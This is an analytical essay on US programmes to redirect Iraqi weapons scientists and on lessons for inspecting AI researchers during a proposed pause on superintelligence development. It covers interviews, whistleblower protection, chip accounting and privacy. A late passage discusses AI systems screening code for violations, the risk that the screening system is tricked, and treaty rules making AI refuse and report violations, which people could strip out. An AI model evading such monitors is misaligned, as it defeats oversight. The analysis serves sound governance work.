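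### The Energy Department's projects

The US Energy Department ran a smaller effort, reviewed in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). At the State Department's request, the department began looking in 2004 for Iraqi scientists and civilian projects for them. By May 2007 it had spent about $2.7 million and approved 29 projects, including studies of radon exposure and of radioactive material in Baghdad's water catchment, and the development of salt-tolerant wheat.

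These were sensible subjects for Iraq, but the projects were short because of the violence. Officials at Sandia National Laboratories, which ran most of the projects, acknowledged that the majority had no commercial potential. Scientists could earn some money from them but were unlikely to get permanent jobs.

Smallwood and Liimatainen repeat a criticism that the Energy Department spent too much of its money in the United States. The auditors report that 97 per cent of the spending for Libya went to the department's own American laboratories, but they give no such figure for Iraq. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, told UPI that the department should have moved into Iraq and Libya faster and on a larger scale.

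The GAO report contains no audit of the State Department's centre. Dehgan says that the emergency fund's financial reviewers were very happy with his records, which included three bids for every purchase. This gives some assurance that he spent the money properly, but it doesn't show that the spending helped anyone find work.

### The end of the stipends

By 2009 the State Department had become dissatisfied with the centre, according to its leaked cable *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program (ISEP)* (2009). The centre had been meant as a place for scientists to meet, study and work, but its building "has been used primarily to distribute monthly stipends". Dehgan had warned in 2004 that scientists who were used to having influence could not just be paid to sit at home.

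The department also gave up a Green Zone villa that cost about $216,000 a year and had too little space for training. With that expense and the stipends, the original $2 million could not have lasted until 2009, so the department must have found more money.

The programme had engaged more than 140 experts since 2003, only about 20 more than the membership Smallwood reports for his first year. The cable gives the same figure for current membership. If both figures are accurate, hardly anyone had left, whereas a successful employment programme should lose members as they settle into jobs.

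The department planned to end all stipends by March 2010 and pay scientists only for specific work. It would put more money into conferences, training and research projects in Iraq, and open them to younger scientists who had relevant skills but had never worked on weapons. It expected the existing members to object. Smallwood and Liimatainen describe the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program as the centre's replacement, but the cable uses the name for the whole programme from 2003. The cable is probably right, since it came from the department that ran the programme.

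One of the new grants, for research on salty soil and water management, opened in November 2009. The Arab Science and Technology Foundation's *ASTF Funding Activity* lists 39 applicants and six winners, who could receive up to $50,000 per project. Applicants had to be working in that field but did not need a weapons background. Competition probably produced better research than the stipends had, but it offered little to older weapons chemists with no experience in soil research.

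The State Department intended to stop funding a separate programme for Iraqi scientists by 2014 and leave the work to its specialised programmes on biological, chemical and nuclear security, but its work in Iraq continued after that. Its *FY24 Iraq NOFO*, a funding notice for the 2024 financial year, describes the Iraq programme's task as securing chemical and biological materials, equipment, technology and expertise. Finding jobs for Saddam Hussein's former weapons staff is no longer the programme's main purpose.

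### The Soviet model

American officials modelled the Baghdad centre loosely on science centres that had opened in Russia and Ukraine after the Soviet Union collapsed. The former Soviet experts had suffered large pay cuts, but most of their institutes were still standing, and the hierarchy from directors down to technicians was intact. A foreign government could agree a civilian project with a director, and his staff could begin work in their own laboratory. In Baghdad, the experts often had no laboratory or director.

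This difference probably mattered more than the amount of money per person. Hunter and Salama report that the United States gave more than $600 million to projects employing over 58,000 former Soviet scientists, or about $10,300 each. That is less than the $16,700 per member in Baghdad. But the Soviet projects could add to the pay of people who already had a workplace, while the Baghdad centre first had to buy a generator.

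The programmes for former Soviet weapons scientists also achieved less than their admirers believed. Wolfsthal wrote in a 2003 Carnegie Endowment proposal for an Iraqi amnesty that more than 50,000 scientists had found peaceful jobs. But people who took part in the projects did not necessarily find jobs, and many were not weapons scientists. GAO examined 97 of the Energy Department's projects in the former Soviet Union and found that 54 per cent of the 6,453 people paid had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 15 per cent were born in 1970 or later, so they were unlikely to have worked on Soviet weapons.

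The department also accepted job numbers without checking them. It reported 350 new jobs at one Russian institute, whose officials said only 160 people had been employed, most of them part-time. Overall, it claimed 2,790 long-term private jobs and said it had supported 16,770 people, or one job for every six people supported. The Baghdad centre's rate was slightly higher, at one in five, but Soviet participants usually had an institute post to go back to.

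### Reserve staff, reserve money and one lead office

Smallwood and Liimatainen propose that the United States keep a reserve of scientists who could leave their jobs at short notice the next time a government falls and its weapons experts lose their work. They would meet government staff every quarter, study countries where a programme might be needed and learn the administrative procedures. The reserve would be cheap and might well have prevented the two-month gap, but it would not have made Baghdad safer, and some reservists might have refused to go.

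Smallwood and Liimatainen's second proposal is a reserve budget. An agency normally waits 18 to 24 months between asking for extra money and spending it. The disarmament fund that provided the first $2 million was faster because its money did not expire at the end of the year and was exempt from many legal restrictions. But it was designed for short jobs, such as removing nuclear material from a warehouse, whereas scientists may need support for years. The reserve would be a similar fund for redirection, and each programme would move into the normal budget within three years.

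This is the most useful of the three ideas because it deals directly with the missing $20 million. It would not have released the $37.5 million, which was Iraqi money. Congress could also refuse to continue a programme after three years, and the experts would lose their support again.

The case for a single lead office is strong in principle, because an office that controlled budget requests could have told the White House that most of the announced money did not exist. But it would need more than the title. In 2004 the State Department could not get names from the Iraq Survey Group or wholehearted cooperation from the Defense Department. By 2007, according to GAO, State already had overall responsibility for coordinating help to Iraqi scientists. A lead office would also need the authority to make other agencies share information, and ideally a say in whom the military detained.

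### What would count as success

The programme could reasonably be judged by how many experts with rare skills it reached, and how many of those were supporting themselves through civilian work, in Iraq or abroad, a year or two after their stipends stopped. Neither number is known. Nobody had a reliable list of the experts, so the centre could not tell what share it had reached. Its stipends continued until about 2010, which left little chance to see how members managed without them. Officials counted members instead, which showed that the centre was active but not whether it was effective.

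It would have been harder still to show that the programme prevented proliferation. Even if no member ever helped an armed group, that would be weak evidence. If each of the 120 members had a 1 per cent chance of doing so without the programme, and they acted independently, there would be a 30 per cent chance that none did even if the programme had no effect. If the programme halved each member's risk, that chance would rise to 55 per cent. Investigators who found no recruits could not tell whether the stipends had worked or whether the members had never been much of a danger.

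Asking the experts about their intentions would have given earlier but less reliable information. The State Department's *Nonproliferation of WMD Expertise* cites a 2003 survey in which 20 per cent of Russian scientists with weapons expertise said they would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq for a year or more. The centre could have asked applicants a similar question when they joined and again later. Many would have lied, especially to officials they suspected of wanting to arrest them, so it would have been better for an independent Iraqi or Arab organisation to run the survey.

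With only one American on the staff, research of this kind was unlikely in the first year. Tracking members afterwards would also have required records of their addresses and employers, which could have got them killed if insurgents obtained them. A careful evaluator could have reduced that risk by storing the records outside Iraq and publishing only totals.

In 2019 the State Department offered $300,000 for an evaluation of its work in Iraq, inviting applications through a notice titled *Evaluation of Cooperative Threat Reduction Programming in Iraq*. This was more than 15 years after the programme's launch and about nine years after the last stipends were due. By then, many of the original members would have been difficult to find.

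## Monitoring AI researchers during a pause

Some researchers want governments to agree on a pause in developing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Inspectors monitoring such a pause would face several of the problems that inspectors met in Iraq. They would have to find out who could do the banned work, question those people, protect anyone who reported a violation and keep track of the rest. No government has agreed to a pause, and the plans for monitoring one have never been tried, so Iraq is a useful test of whether they could work.

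Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries under the treaty. The researchers fear that companies will build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to control it, and that this could cause human extinction.

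### Why a pause would cover research

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips, which adjust the model step by step. They can improve the model by using more chips, better data or better methods. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings.

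These limits would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could stay under the limit and still build a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training outside monitored buildings, and better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

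Research is harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), a follow-up on this problem by the draft's first author, cites a finding that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind two well-known models. A group with eight of these chips, which cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, would be well within the draft's limit, and nobody would be monitoring its equipment. The group would still need many more chips to find out which ideas were worth using, because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. But inspectors who watched only large clusters would miss much of the early work, which is the main argument for monitoring the people who do it.

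### The proposals

Article IX of the draft treaty would have each country set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers who work close to the banned areas, tell them what is prohibited and punish violations. It suggests three methods for international checks:

- interviews with people who used to do restricted research or now work in related areas, conducted by the United States and China;
- monitoring of those people's employment;
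- American and Chinese auditors based in high-risk organisations, such as former AI research companies.

In a version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, Article IX would track the researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs. It would also put an international body, instead of the two leading powers, in charge of the interviews and audits.

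Scher's follow-up lists 28 possible mechanisms and warns that some might be undesirable. Eight are meant to find or prevent secret projects, 12 to monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five to check how people use known chips, and three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The mechanisms include rewards for whistleblowers, lie detectors, sting operations, monitoring software on work computers, and statements signed by at least five employees that their organisation is doing no restricted research. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding secret projects, and automated checks of code to work best in declared organisations.

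Two other proposals rely more on chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six largely independent layers of checks on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three layers use features of the chips or devices attached to them, and three use people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the layers that use people would be the quickest to set up, but are unsure how reliable they would be.

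Harack, Trager and colleagues are more sceptical in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They write that interviews and whistleblowing have "severe limitations in high-stakes environments", because a government can keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only loyal people. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic throughout, but this one about government control of witnesses describes Iraq in the 1990s quite well.

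### How many people would be covered

The number depends on how much skill counts. Scher and colleagues give estimates for several groups:

| Group | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced models | Hundreds | One laboratory head would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget |
| Researchers at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Six companies' published lists have 2,708 names, and other companies publish too little to count |
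| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts, mostly people without crucial skills |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of online courses and software platforms |

They conclude that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to restricted research, and Scher later calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. The lists of contributors are a rough guide because companies define a contributor differently. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists also leave out most of the people who build data centres or supply equipment. These people could not invent a new training method, but they might notice a secret project.

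Interviewing even 5,000 people would take almost 18 years at UNMOVIC's rate in early March 2003, when it held ten private interviews in 13 days. Two large governments could afford 18 times UNMOVIC's capacity, which would be enough to finish in one year, but the interviewers would need to understand the research.

Most researchers would probably obey a ban, so inspectors would be looking for a small minority. Scher informally guesses that total effort on this kind of research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level if governments made it illegal and enforced the law credibly.

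### Naming the researchers

Iraq declared only about an eighth of the chemical weapons staff inspectors eventually identified. AI researchers should be easier to find, since many of them sign papers and have public profiles. An inspection agency could compare those papers and profiles with companies' staff lists. Baker and colleagues also suggest testing whether the people on a list know what someone in their job should know, and checking whether the number of people listed is normal for the work. The knowledge test would have helped UNMOVIC, because the list it got from Baghdad was reportedly padded with people who had no background in weapons.

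Article IX does not explicitly require governments to hand over names. The disarmament paragraphs of Resolution 687 did not either, and inspectors in Iraq waited 11 years for the right to a list. A treaty could avoid this delay by making every AI company declare its technical staff on the day the pause begins. Records would be up to date, and a company would find it hard to remove someone whose former colleagues were also on the list.

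The list would go out of date as new people entered the field. A student who finished a doctorate two years into the pause and went straight into a secret government project might never have published. UNSCOM's records had the same weakness after 1998. Inspectors could ask universities for the names of new graduates, but the list would include many people who had never worked on a restricted subject.

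### Speaking without the employer or the state

The draft treaty says that a researcher's home state may oversee an interview "to ensure no misconduct". Misconduct is a reasonable concern, because American and Chinese officials would be questioning each other's leading scientists and might try to recruit them or learn commercial secrets. But an official who listens in order to protect the researcher also hears everything the researcher says. Iraqi witnesses knew that their minders could hear everything they said, too.

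Baker and colleagues propose a better arrangement. An AI company would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, whether or not they had anything to report, so a long visit would not give anyone away. In Baghdad before March 2003, nearly all the scientists refused private interviews, so anyone who accepted one stood out. Compulsory visits would avoid this problem. If some employees still refused to answer questions, this would prove little, for the same reasons as in Iraq.

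Inspectors could also ask employees to check their employer's claims. An employee would sit at a supervised computer, with the screen turned away from the inspectors and the company's representative, read the company's confidential description of his or her work, and say whether it was accurate. Inspectors could learn that a declaration was false without seeing any code. UNSCOM might have learned something by showing the ordinary staff of the Al Dora vaccine plant Iraq's account of what the plant had made.

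To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on what inspectors could ask, and employees could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for more. But an employer who may ask about the questions can easily ask about the answers too, so employees could take such complaints to a neutral office instead. Baker and colleagues also mention hiring citizens of third countries as interviewers, which might reduce the suspicion of spying.

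None of this would stop a government from threatening a researcher before the visit or questioning him afterwards. These measures would work best where the employer was breaking the rules without the state's help, because the researcher could then turn to the police and the courts. A researcher in a secret state project would be in much the same position as an Iraqi scientist.

### Whistleblowers and their families

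Article X of the draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents, and help to leave safely. It also bans retaliation against relatives and close associates, and cancels any contract that forbids reporting a violation. This offer goes further than Resolution 1441, which only allowed inspectors to "facilitate" the departure of witnesses and their families.

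The draft leaves the hardest part of the Iraqi problem unsolved. Inspectors in 2003 needed Iraq to let a scientist's family leave. Under the draft, a whistleblower's family might also need permission to leave from the state the whistleblower was accusing. The family could travel before the whistleblower made a report, but an unexplained departure might attract attention. This would be much less of a problem for someone at a private company in a country with free travel.

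The draft protects people who report violations in good faith. A researcher who truthfully told inspectors that a suspected project did not exist might not qualify, even though his government might punish him for talking to them at all. The American bill to give Iraqi scientists residence had a similar weakness. Protection should cover anyone endangered by an interview, whatever they said.

Scher's model for rewarding whistleblowers is the American financial regulator's programme, which gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A government that ran a secret AI project would be unlikely to pay a fine, so the countries in the agreement would have to set up a reward fund in advance. Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that investigators could confirm independently, which would discourage people from inventing a secret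 laboratory as Curveball invented his mobile factories. Whistleblowers would need protection before their allegations were confirmed, so officials would have to decide on it separately.

### Checking what people say

Growth media that Iraq could not account for helped UNSCOM show that Iraq's story about its biological weapons was false. Records of chip sales could help inspectors in the same way. If a country had bought 100,000 AI chips and inspectors could find only 98,000, they could ask its data-centre staff about the missing 2,000. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is a known and finite quantity, so the more of it inspectors account for, the less is left for a hidden project. This works only if inspectors can also rule out secret chip production, and it works badly for research that needs only a few chips.

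Using a restricted method may leave evidence. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips to look for new methods. A group might develop a method secretly on a few chips and then need a large monitored cluster to make full use of it. If inspectors found the method there, they would know that someone had done restricted research, though they would still have to find out who. Traces of VX on Iraqi equipment similarly showed that someone had made the agent.

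AI researchers also keep notes, code and results, but these are easier to destroy than chemical bombs. Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 and could never fully document the destruction. A company that deleted unfinished experiments just before a pause, perhaps only to protect trade secrets, might find it equally hard to show what it had deleted.

On the first day of a pause, AI companies could make a cryptographic commitment to all their research records, which would let inspectors check later that the records hadn't changed. In Harack and colleagues' account, a company runs its data through a program that produces a short string of characters, gives inspectors the string and keeps the data. If the company later reveals the data, inspectors can run the same program and see whether it produces the same string. Inspectors would still need employees to tell them whether the company had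 left anything out.

### Would random interviews find a secret team?

Suppose that a country has 10,000 researchers on its list and that 50 of them work on a secret project. If inspectors interview 5 per cent of the list at random, or 500 people, they will on average interview two or three members of the project.

Suppose also that each member has a 5 per cent chance of revealing the project if asked. The chance that inspectors interview a given member and that he or she talks is 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent. The chance that none of the 50 reveals the project is 0.9975 to the power of 50, or about 88 per cent, so inspectors have about a 12 per cent chance of discovering it. If half the members would talk, that chance rises to 72 per cent.

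| Whom inspectors interview | How many team members would talk if asked | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 5% | 12% |
| 500 at random | 50% | 72% |
| 500 at random | All | 92% |
| 500 at random, with half the team missing from the list | 5% | 6% |
| 500 of the 1,000 likeliest people, a group that includes the whole team | 5% | 72% |
| All 10,000 | 5% | 92% |

Even if every team member would talk, there is an 8 per cent chance that inspectors interview none of them. Knowing whom to interview can help as much as a large increase in candour. If intelligence or chip records narrow the search from 10,000 people to the right 1,000, the same number of interviews is as effective as if ten times as many team members were willing to talk.

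Repeating the interviews helps, but less than one might expect. Five rounds a year apart would give a 47 per cent chance of discovery if people decided afresh each time whether to talk, and about 43 per cent if the same few would always talk and the others never would.

The example also assumes that team members decide independently. A government would choose people it trusted for a secret project and give them all the same instructions, so the true chance that anyone talks could be close to zero. The first private interviews in Baghdad seem to have depended on such government signals. The team's size is realistic, though, since Iraq's biological weapons programme directly involved only about 100 people.

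False reports could be a bigger practical problem than silence. In the first case in the table, inspectors would hear one true disclosure, on average, in eight rounds of 500 interviews. If one in every 500 people outside the team made a false allegation, inspectors would also get about one false report per round, and would have to investigate around eight for every true one. This is another reason to test allegations against chip records or documents before acting on them.

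All 50 members can use a whistleblower channel, not just the two or three whom inspectors happen to choose. It would match the 12 per cent chance if each member had a one in 400 chance of coming forward. Regular interviews could still make coming forward easier by giving people a safe and unremarkable occasion to do so.

### Work for researchers who have to stop

Iraq's experts lost their jobs when the state bodies that employed them collapsed. AI companies could keep operating during a pause, because the draft lets them sell access to existing models and develop AI for particular uses. Many researchers could move to permitted work at the same company, so poverty would be less of a danger than it was in Baghdad. Some might continue banned research because they disagreed with the pause or could not bear to abandon a promising idea, and a salary would do little to change their minds.

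Others would lose their jobs, especially at companies that only did research. Articles VIII and IX of the draft create no fund for them. In their notes, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, as a precedent for both offering jobs and monitoring employment. The precedent is not entirely encouraging, because more than half of the people paid in a sample of similar American projects claimed no experience with these weapons.

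A fund would need $1 billion a year to pay 5,000 researchers $200,000 each. That salary is an invented figure, and some of the researchers would probably have earned much more before the pause. The money should be available before the pause starts, because the Baghdad centre lost its members' trust when most of its expected funding never came.

Some of the researchers could work for the inspectors. UNSCOM sometimes sent people who knew less about a missile than the Iraqi engineers they were questioning, and an AI inspectorate could avoid this by hiring from the companies that had stopped work. These hires should not inspect their former employers or assess close friends, though that rule would be awkward to apply in such a small field.

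Payments could also make it easier to keep track of researchers. Recipients could report once a year where they worked, so inspectors would not have to follow them. But a job title would not show what someone was doing, just as it did not for the chemists at Iraq's Tariq company. A researcher at a medical AI company could be building a diagnostic tool or a better general training method, and both might use similar code.

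### Permitted work and trade secrets

This overlap is the reason for placing auditors inside companies. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher cites this as a precedent. An AI auditor would have a harder job, because much of the research around them would be legal and the rules would depend partly on whether an experiment was likely to improve general-purpose models, which researchers themselves may not know in advance.

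The IAEA's experience in Iraq suggests that visiting AI researchers at their workplaces would be useful during a pause. Its inspectors learned a good deal from talking to people at work, even when formal private interviews failed. An auditor who came in every day could notice that a team had stopped talking about its project, or that a researcher had moved to a building nobody had mentioned.

Software could check much more code than a person could read. Scher suggests that an AI system could screen a company's code and documents and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see its commercial secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure the company submitted everything and nobody could trick the screening system. They would also be relying on AI to decide which AI research was illegal, and would need people to review its decisions.

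People who have not violated an agreement can still obstruct inspectors to protect other secrets. Harack and colleagues cite research arguing that Saddam Hussein obstructed UNSCOM because he feared it would reveal how his security services protected him. AI companies and armed forces would also have legitimate secrets. If they kept an auditor out of a room, the auditor could not easily tell whether it held a legitimate secret or evidence of a violation.

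Companies have begun to promise something similar voluntarily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit reported was voluntary and legally unenforceable. These commitments could give evaluators useful practice, but they don't give foreign governments any right to look for banned research, and the companies can withdraw them.

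### No defeated state

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council imposed inspections on it, backed by an embargo and, by the end, the threat of invasion. Nobody could force inspections on the United States or China in this way. Each would have to accept inspectors because it wanted them in the other country. That could be a better basis for cooperation than Iraq had, but either country could also refuse.

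The draft treaty would require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had agreed by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so each could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection that the other country may not refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this right.

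Smaller countries might be closer to Iraq's position. Under the draft, the coalition could sanction a country that tried to build superintelligence, and could eventually take direct action to disrupt the work. Researchers there might reasonably fear both inspectors from a hostile coalition and threats from their own government.

Talks between the United States and China have not reached the question of monitoring AI researchers during a pause. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on very advanced AI, with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. As of early October, neither had announced negotiations on a pause, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

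### Research done by AI systems

All these plans assume that a secret project would need a fair number of skilled people, but this may stop being true. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force.

According to Scher, the leading AI companies were trying in 2026 to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, but people remained important. He expected the balance to shift substantially within several years. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033.

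These are forecasts, and they leave open how fast automated research would go. AI systems would still need chips to test their ideas, and Scher notes that earlier studies disagree about how much a chip shortage would slow the research.

If AI allowed ten people to do the work of the 50 in the earlier example, the chance of discovering them through 500 random interviews would fall from 12 to about 2.5 per cent. If half of them would talk, the chance would fall from 72 to 22 per cent. Whistleblower programmes would also have fewer potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres, so inspectors might learn more from workers such as electricians than from scientists.

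AI systems are also easier to copy and hide than researchers. The Iraqi scientists' skills were partly practical and decayed after 1991, but a stored model keeps its capabilities. Inspectors would have to concentrate on where capable models were and which chips could run them.

Inspectors could monitor everything an AI system wrote, which would raise far fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a person. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. They admit that people could remove this behaviour, though anyone who did so would be another possible witness.

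### Repression and privacy

A government that registers AI scientists, monitors their work and can imprison them for banned research could use these powers against people who had done nothing dangerous. Scher acknowledges the risk of political repression and damage to legitimate research. The draft treaty's notes suggest that countries might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. With penalties this severe, unclear rules could frighten researchers away from work the treaty was supposed to permit.

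Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already conduct surveillance, inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some publications, and that shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse.

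The comparison is a serious argument for a pause if one accepts their view of superintelligence. It does not justify any particular monitoring method, because a pause could work without some methods. The existing surveillance shows only that governments can watch people closely.

Saddam Hussein's government barred former nuclear weapons scientists from leaving their jobs or the country. A government could do the same to AI researchers and call it compliance with the treaty. The treaty should therefore state that researchers may change jobs and emigrate as long as they report their new employer. Also tracking their whereabouts would add little and could endanger them if the records leaked. Harack and colleagues also warn that governments may object to disclosing details of what key personnel are doing.

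A pause could also do without lie detectors. Scher suggests paying for research to improve them and using them on high-risk researchers and officials, but accepts that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better ones because governments could abuse them. Even a fairly good test would flag many innocent people. If it caught 80 per cent of the 50 people in the secret team and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the other 9,950 researchers, it would flag 1,035 people, of whom only 40 would be guilty.

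Scher argues that a weak signal could still be a reason to investigate further. But with 25 innocent people under suspicion for every guilty one, these investigations would be hard to defend to the researchers and would take up most of the inspectors' time. A confidential whistleblower channel would intrude on far fewer people, and inspectors could search homes and personal computers only when they already had specific evidence.
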